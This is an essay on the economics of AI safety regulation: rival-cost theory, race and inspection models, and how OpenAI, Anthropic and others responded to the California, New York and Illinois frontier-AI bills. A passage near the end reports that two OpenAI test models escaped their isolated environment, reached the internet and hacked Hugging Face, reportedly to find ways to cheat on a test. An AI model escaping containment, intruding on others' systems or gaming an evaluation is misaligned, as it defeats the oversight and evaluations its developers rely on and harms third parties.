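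Unlike the costs in this formula, a yearly audit costs the same however many tokens a developer sells, so it does not make an extra million tokens more expensive to serve. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that early work on raising rivals' costs dealt mainly with costs that grow with output. A fixed cost affects competition mostly by causing a rival to leave the market or discouraging a new one from entering.

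### A $50 million rule

Suppose a safety rule costs a leading developer $50 million a year and would drive out a rival with annual sales of $400 million. The leader wins 30% of those sales, or $120 million, and keeps half of that after paying to serve the new customers. It gains $60 million and pays $50 million, so the rule raises its profit by $10 million a year.

Small changes to these assumptions turn the gain into a loss:

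| What happens | Gain from new customers | Cost of the rule | Change in leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival leaves; leader wins 30% of its sales | $60 million | $50 million | +$10 million |
| Rival leaves; leader wins 20% | $40 million | $50 million | −$10 million |
| Rival has a 50% chance of leaving; leader would win 30% | $30 million on average | $50 million | −$20 million on average |
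| Coverage threshold exempts the rival | $0 | $50 million | −$50 million |

The leader needs to win 25% of the rival's sales to break even. Whether it can depends on where the rival's customers would go. On OpenRouter, customers who leave a closed model seem to move mainly to other closed models, so the developer of a closed model would probably gain more if a closed rival exited than if an open one did. People could also keep using an open-weight model after its developer shut down.

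With $400 million in revenue, this rival would fall below the three state laws' $500 million threshold, unless it belonged to a larger group. If it were exempt, the main duties would apply only to the leader. A company that supports a law with this exemption cannot be trying to burden that rival, although it may hope to burden others above the threshold.

The example ignores future growth. A leader might accept a loss this year to remove a rival that could become much larger. But these sums are small for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was over 300 times the $50 million cost. The direct cost of an audit gives such a company only a weak reason to support or oppose a rule, and a delay to its next model could matter much more.

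### A 60-day delay

Suppose a developer finishes a new model on day 0 and its closest rival will match it on day 120. The developer earns an extra $10 million for each day its model is the best on the market, so the lead is worth $1.2 billion.

A government then requires a 60-day safety review. If the review applies only to the most capable model at the time, the leader starts selling on day 60, but the rival still enters the market on day 120. The review removes half of the leader's four-month lead and costs it $600 million, 12 times as much as the $50 million rule.

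If every developer has to wait 60 days, the rival arrives on day 180. The leader still has 120 days without an equal and loses only the cost of receiving the money two months later. A profit-seeking leader should therefore care much more about which developers have to wait than about the wait itself.

Whether a rival also has to wait depends on how the law defines a covered model. If the law covers all models above a fixed level of capability, the rival has to wait too, because its model reaches the same level. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, a rival that is just catching up never has to wait. A compute threshold may also miss that rival, since some open-weight developers have nearly matched leading models with about a tenth of the compute. The law may not apply to a foreign rival at all.

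The example also assumes that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's release. If the rival catches up by studying or distilling the leader's model, it can't start until the model is available. A 60-day review of the leader's model then delays both companies, even if the law doesn't cover the rival.

Delays can also apply to research, as in the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Three identical developers choose how much of their compute to spend on making their AI systems more capable. A developer that moves faster is more likely to win a commercial prize, but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies' future profits.

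In the main version of the model, the developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. If only one developer adopted the limit, its rivals would slow down too, but not to the limit.

This gives developers a reason besides excluding competitors to want a binding rule. Because the three companies are identical, each does better under the common limit than in the race. But a company that slows down alone gives up some of its chance of winning and gets much less safety in return. According to economic theory, a company can therefore keep racing and still sincerely say that it would slow down if everyone had to.

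The same model predicts that safety audits alone would not slow the race. Gan applies it to the White House agreement of September 2026, which includes audits but no limit on speed, and finds that each company would gain as much from moving faster as it did before.

Gan took the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He then adjusted the model to make racing developers use half their compute for research, so neither the 18 nor the 69 months is a forecast. He could not make the model produce that 50% share if the race took less than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe was below about 12%.

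### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies with a commercial interest in a rule often have allies who want it for moral reasons. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, named this alliance after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists thought selling alcohol on a Sunday was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold it illegally, wanted their legal competitors to close for the day.

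Yandle developed the idea after reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s. He had expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove expensive requirements, but some feared he would succeed. He also found that regulators preferred simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong.

In the alliance, the Baptists make a public case that voters can support, and the bootleggers supply money and political effort. The two groups may disagree on the details. A bootlegger would support a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking, because a drinking ban would hurt his business.

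Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) gives the example of the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups supported the requirement, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because it removed much of the advantage that cleaner western coal had.

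Yandle suggests looking for rules that exempt existing producers, set stricter standards for new ones, or require a particular technology instead of a result. In AI, comparable rules would exempt models already on sale, or require one company's safety test when other tests work as well. A developer that wanted only safety would have little reason to insist on either.

These signs don't prove a commercial motive. A regulator may require a particular test because it is easier to check, and new models may really be more dangerous than old ones. Even if a company does support a rule for profit, the people who support it for safety may still be right, because a rule can reduce a serious risk and also make one company richer.

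Yandle himself called the theory "crude". Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that voters do not appear in the original article, although politicians may support a rule simply because it is popular. The theory also treats bootleggers and Baptists as separate people, but the head of an AI company may both fear a catastrophe and stand to profit from a rule that addresses it.

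### How each source of market power affects a firm's preferences

The table below gives predictions of how a leading developer would respond to five kinds of rule, depending on what protects it from rivals. They are inferences from the theories above and from how each source of market power works. They assume that the rule covers the developer's main rivals and that the developer cares only about profit.

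Fixed duties are tests, audits and reports that the law spells out in advance. Approval before release means an agency must clear each model against published criteria. Compute limits cap the chips or operations that a developer may use for training. Data rules restrict what a developer may train on, or require it to disclose or share data. Under case-by-case licensing, officials decide at their own discretion who may develop or sell a model.

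| Rule | Compute protects the firm | Know-how protects it | Data and customers protect it | Political access protects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed duties | **Accept:** cost is small beside spending on chips, and chip contracts are unaffected | **Accept audits, resist publication:** rivals could copy published methods | **Accept:** large sales spread the cost, and an audit may reassure cautious customers | **Oppose:** published duties leave officials less room to grant favours |
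| Approval before release | **Accept if rivals wait too:** it keeps its chips and can train the next model meanwhile | **Oppose:** waiting uses up a short lead, unless rivals can copy only after release | **Mildly oppose:** most customers stay during the wait, but new data arrive later | **Favour if officials can speed up reviews:** it may wait less than rivals |
| Compute limits | **Oppose:** a cap stops it from using its extra chips to stay ahead | **Favour:** with equal compute, better methods decide who leads | **Mildly favour:** rivals cannot win its customers with a much larger training run | **Favour if officials can grant exemptions:** otherwise it has little at stake |
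| Data rules | **Accept limits on data:** it can use its chips to generate training text | **Oppose disclosure:** data choices are part of its know-how | **Oppose sharing:** but favour limits on new collection that let it keep old data | **Favour if officials can grant exemptions:** otherwise it has little at stake |
| Case-by-case licensing | **Oppose:** a refusal could leave expensive chips idle | **Oppose:** it may have to reveal its methods and cannot predict the delay | **Mixed:** refusing newcomers protects it, but a refusal of its own model could drive customers away | **Favour:** discretion makes its contacts valuable |

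A firm's response to fixed duties reveals little about what protects it from competition, because three of the four kinds of firm should accept them. Its response to compute limits is more informative, since a firm that depends on having more chips should oppose a cap that a firm with better methods would welcome. Support for case-by-case licensing helps identify firms that rely on political access, because most others have reason to fear it.

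The details of a rule can reverse these predictions. A limit on the growth of each company's compute would preserve the advantage of whichever company already has the most chips, so that company might support it. Even a firm with good political contacts would oppose giving regulators discretion if it expected its opponents to win the next election. Developers have several sources of market power, which may give them conflicting reasons to support or oppose a rule.

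Companies can also respond to a rule by changing their prices or products. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer that charges an app builder little to use its model. As the app builder learns to work with that model, switching to a rival becomes harder. The developer accepts less money now because it expects to keep the customer.

Suppose a law then requires the developer to publish everything that would help people adapt its model. Some of that information also makes a rival's model easier to adopt. If the developer can no longer keep the app builder as a customer, it has no reason to charge a low fee now, so it raises the fee. In some versions of the economic model, the higher fee does more harm than the extra openness does good. If the app builder can take most of what it has learned to another AI model, the harm can disappear.

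### When competition lowers safety

The theories described so far predict whether a firm will want a rule. Economists have also modelled how much a firm will spend on safety with and without a rule.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety work slows the team down. The model's other parameters are the number of teams (n), how much a team minds losing to another (e, from 0 to 1), and how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety (μ).

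Suppose no team knows how skilled it or its rivals are, and one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The team's chance of winning was 1/n, so the lower safety costs it d/n. At the level where the team no longer gains by changing its safety, these two effects are equal:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

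If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If two teams mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), both choose complete safety.

Adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows its own skill but not its rivals'. The most skilled team then usually wins, and it has little need to cut corners on safety.

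Competition can lower safety even when careless companies bear the cost of their own accidents. Companies bear that cost in the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where they can skip safety work to save money and move faster. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds inspectors to this model. If skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, companies would earn more in total by all being safe when the risk of disaster is above 33%, but without inspectors they tend to choose safety only when the risk is above 78%.

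Inspectors can close this gap if companies expect them to notice unsafe work. Bova and colleagues find that paying inspectors only for violations they catch is a mistake. Once companies behave well, inspectors earn nothing and stop investing in better tests, so companies can cut corners again with little risk of being caught. They recommend paying inspectors regularly unless they miss a violation they should have found.

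The size of the penalty matters as well as the chance of detection. If complying with California's law cost $50 million, a company that considered only the $1 million maximum fine for a single violation would break the law even if it were certain to be caught. Most reasons to comply must therefore come from other consequences, such as repeated fines, court orders, lawsuits or the loss of customers.

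*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that pressure from rivals leads to risk-taking. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. The results suggest that firms that are behind may resist safety rules more than leaders do, though people playing a game have much less at stake than companies.

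### When a weak rule backfires

Safety often depends on both the developer of a general model and the app builder that adapts it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule that applies only to the app builder can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest model, a developer and an app builder share the revenue from a product, and customers pay more if the product is safer. The developer chooses its safety level first, and the app builder then adds to it. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. In the example below, the companies split the revenue equally, and revenue equals the safety level of the final product.

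| | No rule | App builder must reach 0.49 | Developer must reach 0.5, app builder 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety added by app builder | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Safety of final product | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| App builder's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

The weak rule requires slightly less safety than the companies would have provided without it. But under the rule, the developer can be sure that the app builder will have to make up any shortfall. The developer therefore does no safety work and earns more, while the app builder pays for all of it and makes almost no profit.

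The stronger rule doubles the product's safety and raises both companies' profits by a third. Without it, each company would like the other to do more for safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. The rule makes such a promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

A profit-seeking AI developer should therefore favor weak rules that apply only to companies using its model. It may also support strict rules that apply both to itself and to those companies. An observer could easily mistake this support for an attempt to exclude competitors, but the economic model includes no competitors, and the developer supports the strict rules because it wants reliable partners.

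### When competition raises safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about competition. The paper considers a developer that supplies a model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives bad advice, the agency loses money through fines or damage to its reputation. Spending on safety reduces these losses.

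An agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs than its rivals and can take customers from them. The agency gains from this, but the industry as a whole has no more customers than before. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Suppose five agencies offer services that are partly interchangeable (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). By the paper's formulas, an agency that lowers its own costs then gains about 2.3 times as much as the industry as a whole gains from that reduction. If doubling the safety data halves the losses from accidents, each agency spends enough to reach about 1.5 times the safety level that would maximize industry profit.

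Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer, because competition also reduces each agency's sales and profits. Each agency then has less to gain from improving its service, and total safety investment can fall.

In this economic model, the developer may spend too little on safety because its safety work helps every agency, but it receives only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. A legal minimum for this work can therefore raise both safety and total profit if it isn't too strict, but an excessive minimum could make the developer leave the market.

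### Why the models disagree

| Model | What safety work does for a company | Who bears the cost of an accident | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Slows it down in a race | Everyone | More rivals usually mean less safety |
| Bova and colleagues | Costs money and slows it down | The careless company | Companies may skip safety unless inspectors are likely to catch them |
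| Laufer and colleagues | Raises revenue, which two companies share | No separate accident cost | A weak rule for app builders alone lowers safety |
| Tsoy | Reduces the cost of accidents | The company using the model | Competition raises safety above the level best for industry profit |

In the models where competition lowers safety, the fastest company wins a large prize and safety work slows companies down. Tsoy assumes that safer products help a company compete, and he excludes catastrophic risks. Both views could be right about the same developer. It may work hard to stop its AI model from insulting customers, who would notice at once, but do too little to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

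Gan separates two reasons that companies race: they hope to win the prize, and they ignore the harm they could cause others. The prize accounts for 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing, compared with the common limit, if the risk at full speed is 75%, and for 44% if it is 25%. Each figure is an average over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. If the figures are roughly right, making companies pay for the harm they cause would not be enough to stop a race.

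Laufer and Tsoy also disagree about whether weak rules backfire, because their app builders react differently when the developer does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated app builder adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done. A legal minimum forces it to fill any gap the developer leaves below that minimum, which gives the developer a new reason to do less. In Tsoy's model, the app builder makes up for the developer even without a law because it wants to reach a certain level of safety, so a minimum below that level changes nothing.

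Researchers could test this difference by looking at what app builders did after a developer released a model with weaker safeguards. If app builders added more protections without being legally required to, Tsoy's assumption would be more realistic. If their efforts stayed the same and their products became less safe, a weak rule for app builders would be more likely to backfire.

### What profit leaves out

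The profit a company expects under a safety rule depends partly on what its managers believe about risk. In the example of the $50 million rule, suppose the managers think the rule would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by five percentage points. If their company would have to pay for the accident, they would expect the rule to save $50 million on average, which equals its cost. Managers who thought the rule had no effect on risk would expect to lose $50 million.

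Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent disasters, but only up to a point, because the company can't pay more than it is worth. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster ten times larger than one that would already bankrupt it. Its managers may still have a non-financial reason to prevent the larger disaster, since they or their families could die in it.

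Reputation can lead a company to support rules for its competitors. If one developer's model causes a serious accident, customers and governments may lose trust in all developers. A careful developer would want rules that bind careless ones, even if it gained no customers from them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models mostly describe winner-takes-all races, and lists the effects of users' trust and public scandals among the open questions.

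Employees can also influence a company's position on safety rules. If a developer would save $50 million by defeating a safety bill, but 100 researchers would resign in protest and cost $1 million each to replace, opposing the bill would lose it money. This pressure should be strongest on developers that rely on their employees' know-how. Staff could also push a developer to oppose a rule if they thought it would block useful research.

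Finally, some developers have legal structures that let them pursue aims other than profit. Anthropic started as a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. The directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This lets them accept a costly safety rule, but an outsider can't tell from the legal structure how much profit they would give up for it. Shareholders still choose the directors of most companies and can sell their shares, so a developer that depends on investors for its next data centre may have less freedom in practice than its legal form allows.

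## What have developers done when safety laws were proposed?

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI went from opposing California's first frontier safety bill to asking for stricter laws. Anthropic cautiously approved of that bill and later proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models. Much less is publicly known about the positions of Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Economic theory predicts some of these positions but does not explain why OpenAI changed its mind about SB 53 within a year.

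### Each company's position

The table draws on the companies' letters, official lists of supporters and opponents, and press reports. A dash means that no position appears in any of these sources.

| Company | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Federal or state law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Not on the official list; asked for another way to comply; supported it after signing | Supported at signing | Supported while pending | Prefers federal; backs similar state laws until Congress acts |
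| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Supported while pending | Supported at signing | Supported while pending | Prefers federal; backs state laws meanwhile |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Not on the official list | Lobbied; direction unclear | No immediate reply to reporters | — |
| Meta | Opposed | Not on the official list | Lobbied; direction unclear | No immediate reply to reporters | — |
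| Microsoft | Neutral | Not on the official list | — | — | Prefers federal |
| xAI | Owner in favour; no company letter | Not on the official list | — | No immediate reply to reporters | — |

OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice. These documents don't cover how other developers responded to it. They also show developers' preference for federal law more clearly than their position on preemption. A company can want a federal law without wanting Congress to cancel state laws before passing one.

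A company that is missing from an official list may still oppose a bill through a trade association. While SB 1047 was before the legislature, Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft each lobbied against it directly or belonged to groups that did. Members do not always agree with their trade group, so the table leaves these groups out.

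### SB 1047 divided the developers

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess each model before release, hire an outside auditor, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. According to the California State Assembly, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the compute used for training, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

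In its letter against California's AI safety bill, OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to the state doing the regulating. It argued that federal agencies should handle risks from biological or nuclear weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the company had not criticised any of its provisions, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. The letter therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI disliked state regulation or just this bill's costs.

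Google and Meta objected to the burden a proposed AI safety bill in California would impose. Google warned that the state would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a Meta executive who complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The bill also covered modified versions of a model, which a developer can't control once anyone can download the weights.

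Microsoft told KQED that it had no position on California's AI bill but would prefer federal legislation (*California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*). A Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation the same thing (2024).

The evidence for xAI comes from individuals. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Musk, xAI's owner, called the bill "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass it. xAI's head of legal signed a statement of support, according to *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (Axios, 2024). Musk was in a legal dispute at the time with OpenAI, which opposed the bill, so he may have had several reasons to back it.

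Some opponents said the bill would protect the largest developers from competition. The trade group Chamber of Progress told the California State Assembly that it would "entrench the largest incumbent players". But most of those developers did not support the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Microsoft stayed neutral. They may have expected its costs to outweigh any protection, or doubted that it would protect them.

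### The narrower laws that followed

SB 53 replaced most of these duties with disclosure requirements. As of September 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the six companies on the bill's official list of supporters and opponents, and it was listed as a supporter. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions after late amendments, according to the Assembly's analysis.

Several trade groups opposed SB 53 or asked for changes. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that it covered only large developers, even though small ones such as DeepSeek could also build risky models. Someone could make this argument to burden smaller rivals, or out of a sincere belief that danger depends on the model rather than the developer's size. The legislature instead narrowed the bill's coverage by raising the revenue threshold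 from $100 million to $500 million.

Negotiators also weakened New York's RAISE Act before it became law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that they cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says they also dropped an audit requirement after heavy lobbying by the industry.

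OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when the governor signed the act, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Their statements concern the negotiated version, so they don't show what either company thought of the stricter one. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like RAISE.

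Illinois is a better test because SB 315 includes the yearly independent audits that California and New York dropped. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill before it became law. The trade association NetChoice (2026) testified that the audits could not be done on time because the auditing profession was not ready. Chamber of Progress, which lists Google as a partner, also opposed the bill.

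Industry support for SB 315 was partly strategic. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to build a national standard by copying the New York and California laws. According to the blog AnIntent, which relies on another website, OpenAI had earlier backed a separate Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophes. If that is correct, OpenAI may have worried much more about lawsuits than about audits, since an audit has a predictable cost and a lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt the company.

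### How OpenAI's position changed

On 12 August 2025, while California's SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking for "harmonized" regulation. OpenAI (2025) proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had signed the EU's Code of Practice. It also wanted the state to spare small developers, because "large firms can absorb those costs".

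OpenAI had already made both commitments, so the proposal would have immediately exempted it from separate state duties. A competitor without either commitment would have had to follow California's rules. The final bill included a narrower option that lets the state accept federal laws, regulations or guidance in place of its own incident-reporting rules if the federal standards are at least as strict.

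California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety law, in September 2025. OpenAI supported the law only after he signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI then backed the AI safety laws in New York and Illinois.

OpenAI calls its new approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws one after another, these add up to a national standard in practice, and Congress eventually adopts it. In July 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) set out three things these laws should share: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also warned states against "mission creep" and wanted federal experts, not states, to carry out highly technical reviews and handle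 major national security risks.

Later that month, two models OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts open AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on a test. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, such as breaking into another company's systems, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

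On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The rules would include common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and ways to measure progress towards self-improving AI, and would apply only to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier.

OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, and admitted that it had previously declined to endorse some of them. One of the four, SB 813, sets up a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks. Eight weeks earlier, Lehane had wanted to keep highly technical reviews away from the states. OpenAI still preferred federal assessments, but it now accepted a state system until Congress acted.

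An endorsement is stronger evidence of a developer's views when the bill can still be changed. OpenAI supported SB 53 after the governor signed it and endorsed the four California bills after the legislature had passed them, when opposing them would have achieved little. Its support for SB 315 is stronger evidence because Illinois legislators could still have removed the audits.

### How Anthropic's position changed

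In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic told Wiener that it would support SB 1047 only if he amended it. One of its main objections was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Wiener then removed from the bill a planned state oversight division and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. He told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor, so Anthropic's letter was probably only one influence.

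After these changes, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It called compliance costs manageable for companies like itself and noted that the bill largely exempted smaller developers. It still worried about mandatory audits and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Anthropic favoured flexible rules at that stage, but thought prescriptive ones might make sense in "as little as 2–3 years".

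Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. Anthropic (2025) argued that the bill would turn practices the company already followed into legal duties for everyone, and that without such duties competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This is close to the economic argument that companies in a race may want a common rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

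In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. In 2024, Anthropic had objected to giving the government much milder powers to act before any harm occurred.

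Amodei explained the change by pointing to the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. His proposal came 22 months after the letter that said prescriptive rules might soon make sense. Because Anthropic had described this possible change in advance, its explanation is more credible than one invented afterwards. However, Anthropic decided for itself when the risks had become clear enough.

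### How well the predictions did

The predictions depend on what protects each company from its rivals, which is uncertain. OpenAI's main protection, for example, might be its know-how or its 900 million weekly users.

| Prediction for a profit-seeking developer | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most leaders accept fixed duties such as reports and audits | Anthropic supported SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. OpenAI supported the last two but first sought a way around SB 53's duties. The other four took no clear position | Partly right |
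| One that relies on know-how opposes approval before release | OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic leaned in favour and later proposed stronger powers | Right for OpenAI, wrong for Anthropic |
| One that relies on compute accepts approval if its rivals must wait too | xAI's owner backed SB 1047, but Google opposed it | Split |
| One without political favour wants limits on officials' discretion | Amodei's proposal restricts the power to block models to four risks and asks for protection against favouritism | Right |
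| One keeps its position unless the rule or its source of market power changes | OpenAI first sought an alternative to SB 53's duties, then asked the state to add to them | Wrong |

SB 1047 only roughly matches the predictions about approval, because developers would have decided for themselves, subject to penalties, whether a model was too dangerous to release. They would not have needed an agency's approval first.

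California's SB 53 was much milder than the state's earlier bill, SB 1047, which explains part of what the companies did. A company could oppose SB 1047 and accept SB 53 without changing its mind. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 is harder to explain this way. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's know-how, customers and access to chips did not change enough in a year to reverse its interests.

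Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is also a difficult case. A company that relies on know-how would be expected to resist a review before release, though less strongly if its rivals had to wait too. But a threshold like the 10²⁶ operations in the state laws would not have covered Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5.

There is too little evidence to test the theory properly. Six companies could each have taken a position on four state bills, but they took clear positions in only about 11 of the 24 cases. Eight of these come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The positions are also not independent. New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's SB 53, so a company that had accepted SB 53 had little reason to fight the later ones.

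Correctly predicting that OpenAI and Anthropic would both support SB 315 is weak evidence for a theory, because if each had decided by tossing a coin, both would have supported it one time in four. Their support also can't show what protects them from rivals, since it would be expected under most explanations of their market power.

Leading developers neither always oppose safety laws nor always ask for them. The record of their responses can't show how much a particular source of market power changes a company's position, because the companies also differ in their owners, finances and leaders' beliefs.

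### Why OpenAI may have changed its mind

In August 2026, OpenAI requested monitoring for almost exactly the kind of break-in that its own models had just carried out in the Hugging Face incident. The incident helps explain that request, but OpenAI had supported SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 before it happened, so something else must have started the change in its position.

Politics explains the earlier shift better. OpenAI had complained about a patchwork of state laws since 2024, and a single federal standard would have solved that problem, but Congress didn't pass one. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House Executive* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, but New York's governor signed RAISE eight days later. San Francisco Public Press argues that industry lobbyists failed to get a national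 standard in Washington and settled for closely matching state laws, which were almost as good. On this view, OpenAI wanted uniform rules all along and changed only how it tried to get them.

This would also explain why OpenAI supports only some state rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that the company said nothing about a Florida proposal for criminal penalties and a power to suspend AI companies. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally funds a super PAC that campaigns against state AI rules. Politics explains less well why OpenAI endorsed California bills in September 2026 that went beyond its three-part template.

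Costs that OpenAI had already paid may matter too. Suppose a system for monitoring models during training costs $40 million to build. A law requiring such a system would cost a developer that already has one almost nothing extra, while a rival without one would have to pay the full $40 million.

OpenAI had expanded its monitoring before it asked for stricter rules from California. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company called its new safeguards a source of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary for safety.

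Compliance costs already paid can't fully explain the change, because SB 53 imposed similar duties on every large developer it covered, yet the record shows no similar public change by Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. OpenAI also asked for rules whose compliance costs it had not yet paid, including common rules on when developers should slow or stop, which could delay its own models.

Planned share offerings are another possible reason. A company preparing to sell shares may want to reassure investors that it can manage its risks and won't face different laws in every state. Anthropic confidentially submitted draft listing documents in 2026, but it had already endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and investors might not welcome a government power to block its models. For OpenAI, the only evidence is Quiroz-Gutierrez's observation that its request could help it look responsible to regulators and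 investors.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some California bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. In August 2026, the company also judged that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. This explanation is consistent with how quickly OpenAI changed its position between July and September, but it does not explain why the company began supporting state laws in late 2025.

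OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. Such delays are expensive, which supports the view that its leaders were sincerely worried. But OpenAI had just lost control of two models, so it would have needed to fix its security even if it cared only about profit.

These explanations can all be partly true. The timing suggests that politics, and perhaps costs already paid, mattered most in 2025, and the incident and the new capabilities after July 2026.

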